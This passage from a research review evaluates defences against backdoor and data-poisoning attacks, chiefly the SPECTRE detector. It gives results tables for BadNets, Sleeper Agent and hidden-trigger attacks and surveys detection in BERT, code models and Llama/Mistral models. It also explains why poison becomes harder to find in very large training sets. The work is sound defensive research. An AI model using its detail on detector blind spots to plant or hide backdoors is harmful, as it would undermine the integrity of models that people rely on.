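| BadNets | 20% | All | 85.1% | 97.5% → 95.8% | 76.8% | 99.6% → 99.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 5% | All | 53.6% | 98.7% → 75.9% | 17.2% | 93.6% → 86.3% |
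| Blended | 20% | Last only | 68.5% | 93.9% → 92.5% | 16.0% | 97.7% → 97.6% |
| Hidden trigger | 5% | Last only | 74.4% | 56.4% → 10.9% | 46.4% | 68.1% → 31.3% |

SPECTRE brought attack success below 20% in only one of the eight tests, against the hidden trigger attack, which Hayase and colleagues had left for future work. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE still found more poison on average than any of the other six existing detectors. ASSET found at least 90% of the poison in every test.

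At the same 20% poison rate, SPECTRE had found 98.3% of the BadNets poison and 99.7% of the Blended poison in CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. The drop to 85.1% and 68.5% suggests that fine-tuning makes poison harder to find, though the fine-tuning datasets were also much smaller. Plots of the representations support this explanation, since clean and poisoned images overlapped more after fine-tuning. Poison also made up at least half of the target class in all four attacks, so the tests give little idea of how SPECTRE would do against a small amount of poison in a fine-tuning set.

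### Text and program code

Pan and colleagues ran one test on text, but it did not include SPECTRE. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of sentences, using data that was 10% poisoned. Activation clustering found 80% of the poison but also flagged 18% of the clean examples, and the attack still worked 68% of the time. They suggest that poisoned and clean examples are harder to separate because BERT relies on features from its earlier training. SPECTRE could face the same problem, although whitening might reveal differences that clustering misses.

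Researchers have used spectral signatures on program code since at least 2020, when *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* described two obstacles. It was unclear which of a complex model's activations should represent a program, and the unmodified method did not work well enough. Le and colleagues later found that the usual setting was not the best one in more than two-thirds of their attack scenarios, and that the best number of directions depended on the poison rate. SPECTRE addresses a similar problem by choosing k automatically and weighting several directions, so it might do better on code.

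The easiest audio case would be a network that sorts short recordings into a fixed set of spoken words. It has classes and can produce one representation per recording, so SPECTRE would need little adaptation.

### The QUE score in language models

The closest test on modern language models used the QUE score without the robust estimate. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detector had to tell from the activations which kind of prompt the model was answering.

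On average, a randomly chosen faulty-rule prompt had a higher QUE score than a randomly chosen normal one 93.6% of the time on Mistral and 79.1% of the time on Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other methods that also used unlabeled test data scored 82.8% and 77.8% on Mistral.

These results show that the score can pick out unusual behavior in a language model, but they are not a test of SPECTRE. Johnston and colleagues whitened the activations with the covariance of trusted examples, used anomalies that were not rare, and scored test prompts instead of training data.

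The difference between the two models fits the earlier argument about the shift. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, a post from the same project, measures the squared distance between the two groups' average activations relative to the total variance. This ratio closely tracked how well a detector based on Mahalanobis distance performed, and it was lower for Llama. The QUE score also did poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, even though the model had learned the faulty behavior on some of them.

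### What could replace a class when the output is free text?

A chatbot's training data consist of prompts and written answers, with no fixed set of labels for dividing them into classes. A defender can instead treat the whole dataset as a single class. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) does this with spectral signatures, using 768 numbers from the last hidden state of CodeT5, a code-generation model. SPECTRE could use the same representations, but the failure on unlabeled images suggests that differences between topics could hide the poisoned examples.

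A defender could also group examples by task or by the topic of the prompt. This would remove some natural variation while keeping poison a minority in most groups, provided the attacker spread it widely. Grouping by answer seems closer to using labels, but if every poisoned answer contained the same malicious link, those answers could form a group of their own. SPECTRE would then have no clean majority to compare them with, though a person might notice the repeated link.

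Some newer methods avoid groups when they score examples. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate how each training example would change a language model's output layer. This change is a matrix, and its singular values σⱼ measure its strength in different directions. The method takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get pⱼ, and gives the example the score

−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

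The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, possibly because they teach the model both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. The defender still needs the whole dataset to set the cutoff, which the method places at the low point between two peaks in the distribution of scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, usually with 10% of the data poisoned. The method found every poisoned example, and none of the attacks worked after fine-tuning. It also discarded a lot of clean data; on WebQA, the reported scores imply that more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean. All the attacks added the same sentence with a malicious link, so the results may not carry over to attacks with more varied outputs. They did not include SPECTRE in their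 comparison.

Very large datasets add another difficulty because the poison can be a tiny share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A backdoor needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, so the required share was about 43 times smaller for the largest dataset than for the smallest.

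If each poisoned document kept the same shift, the variance the poison adds would also fall about 43-fold. Chance variation in the measured variances would fall only about 6.6-fold, the square root of 43, so the poison would be harder to detect even with a perfect covariance estimate. Dividing the data into groups would help only if that concentrated the poison in a few of them.
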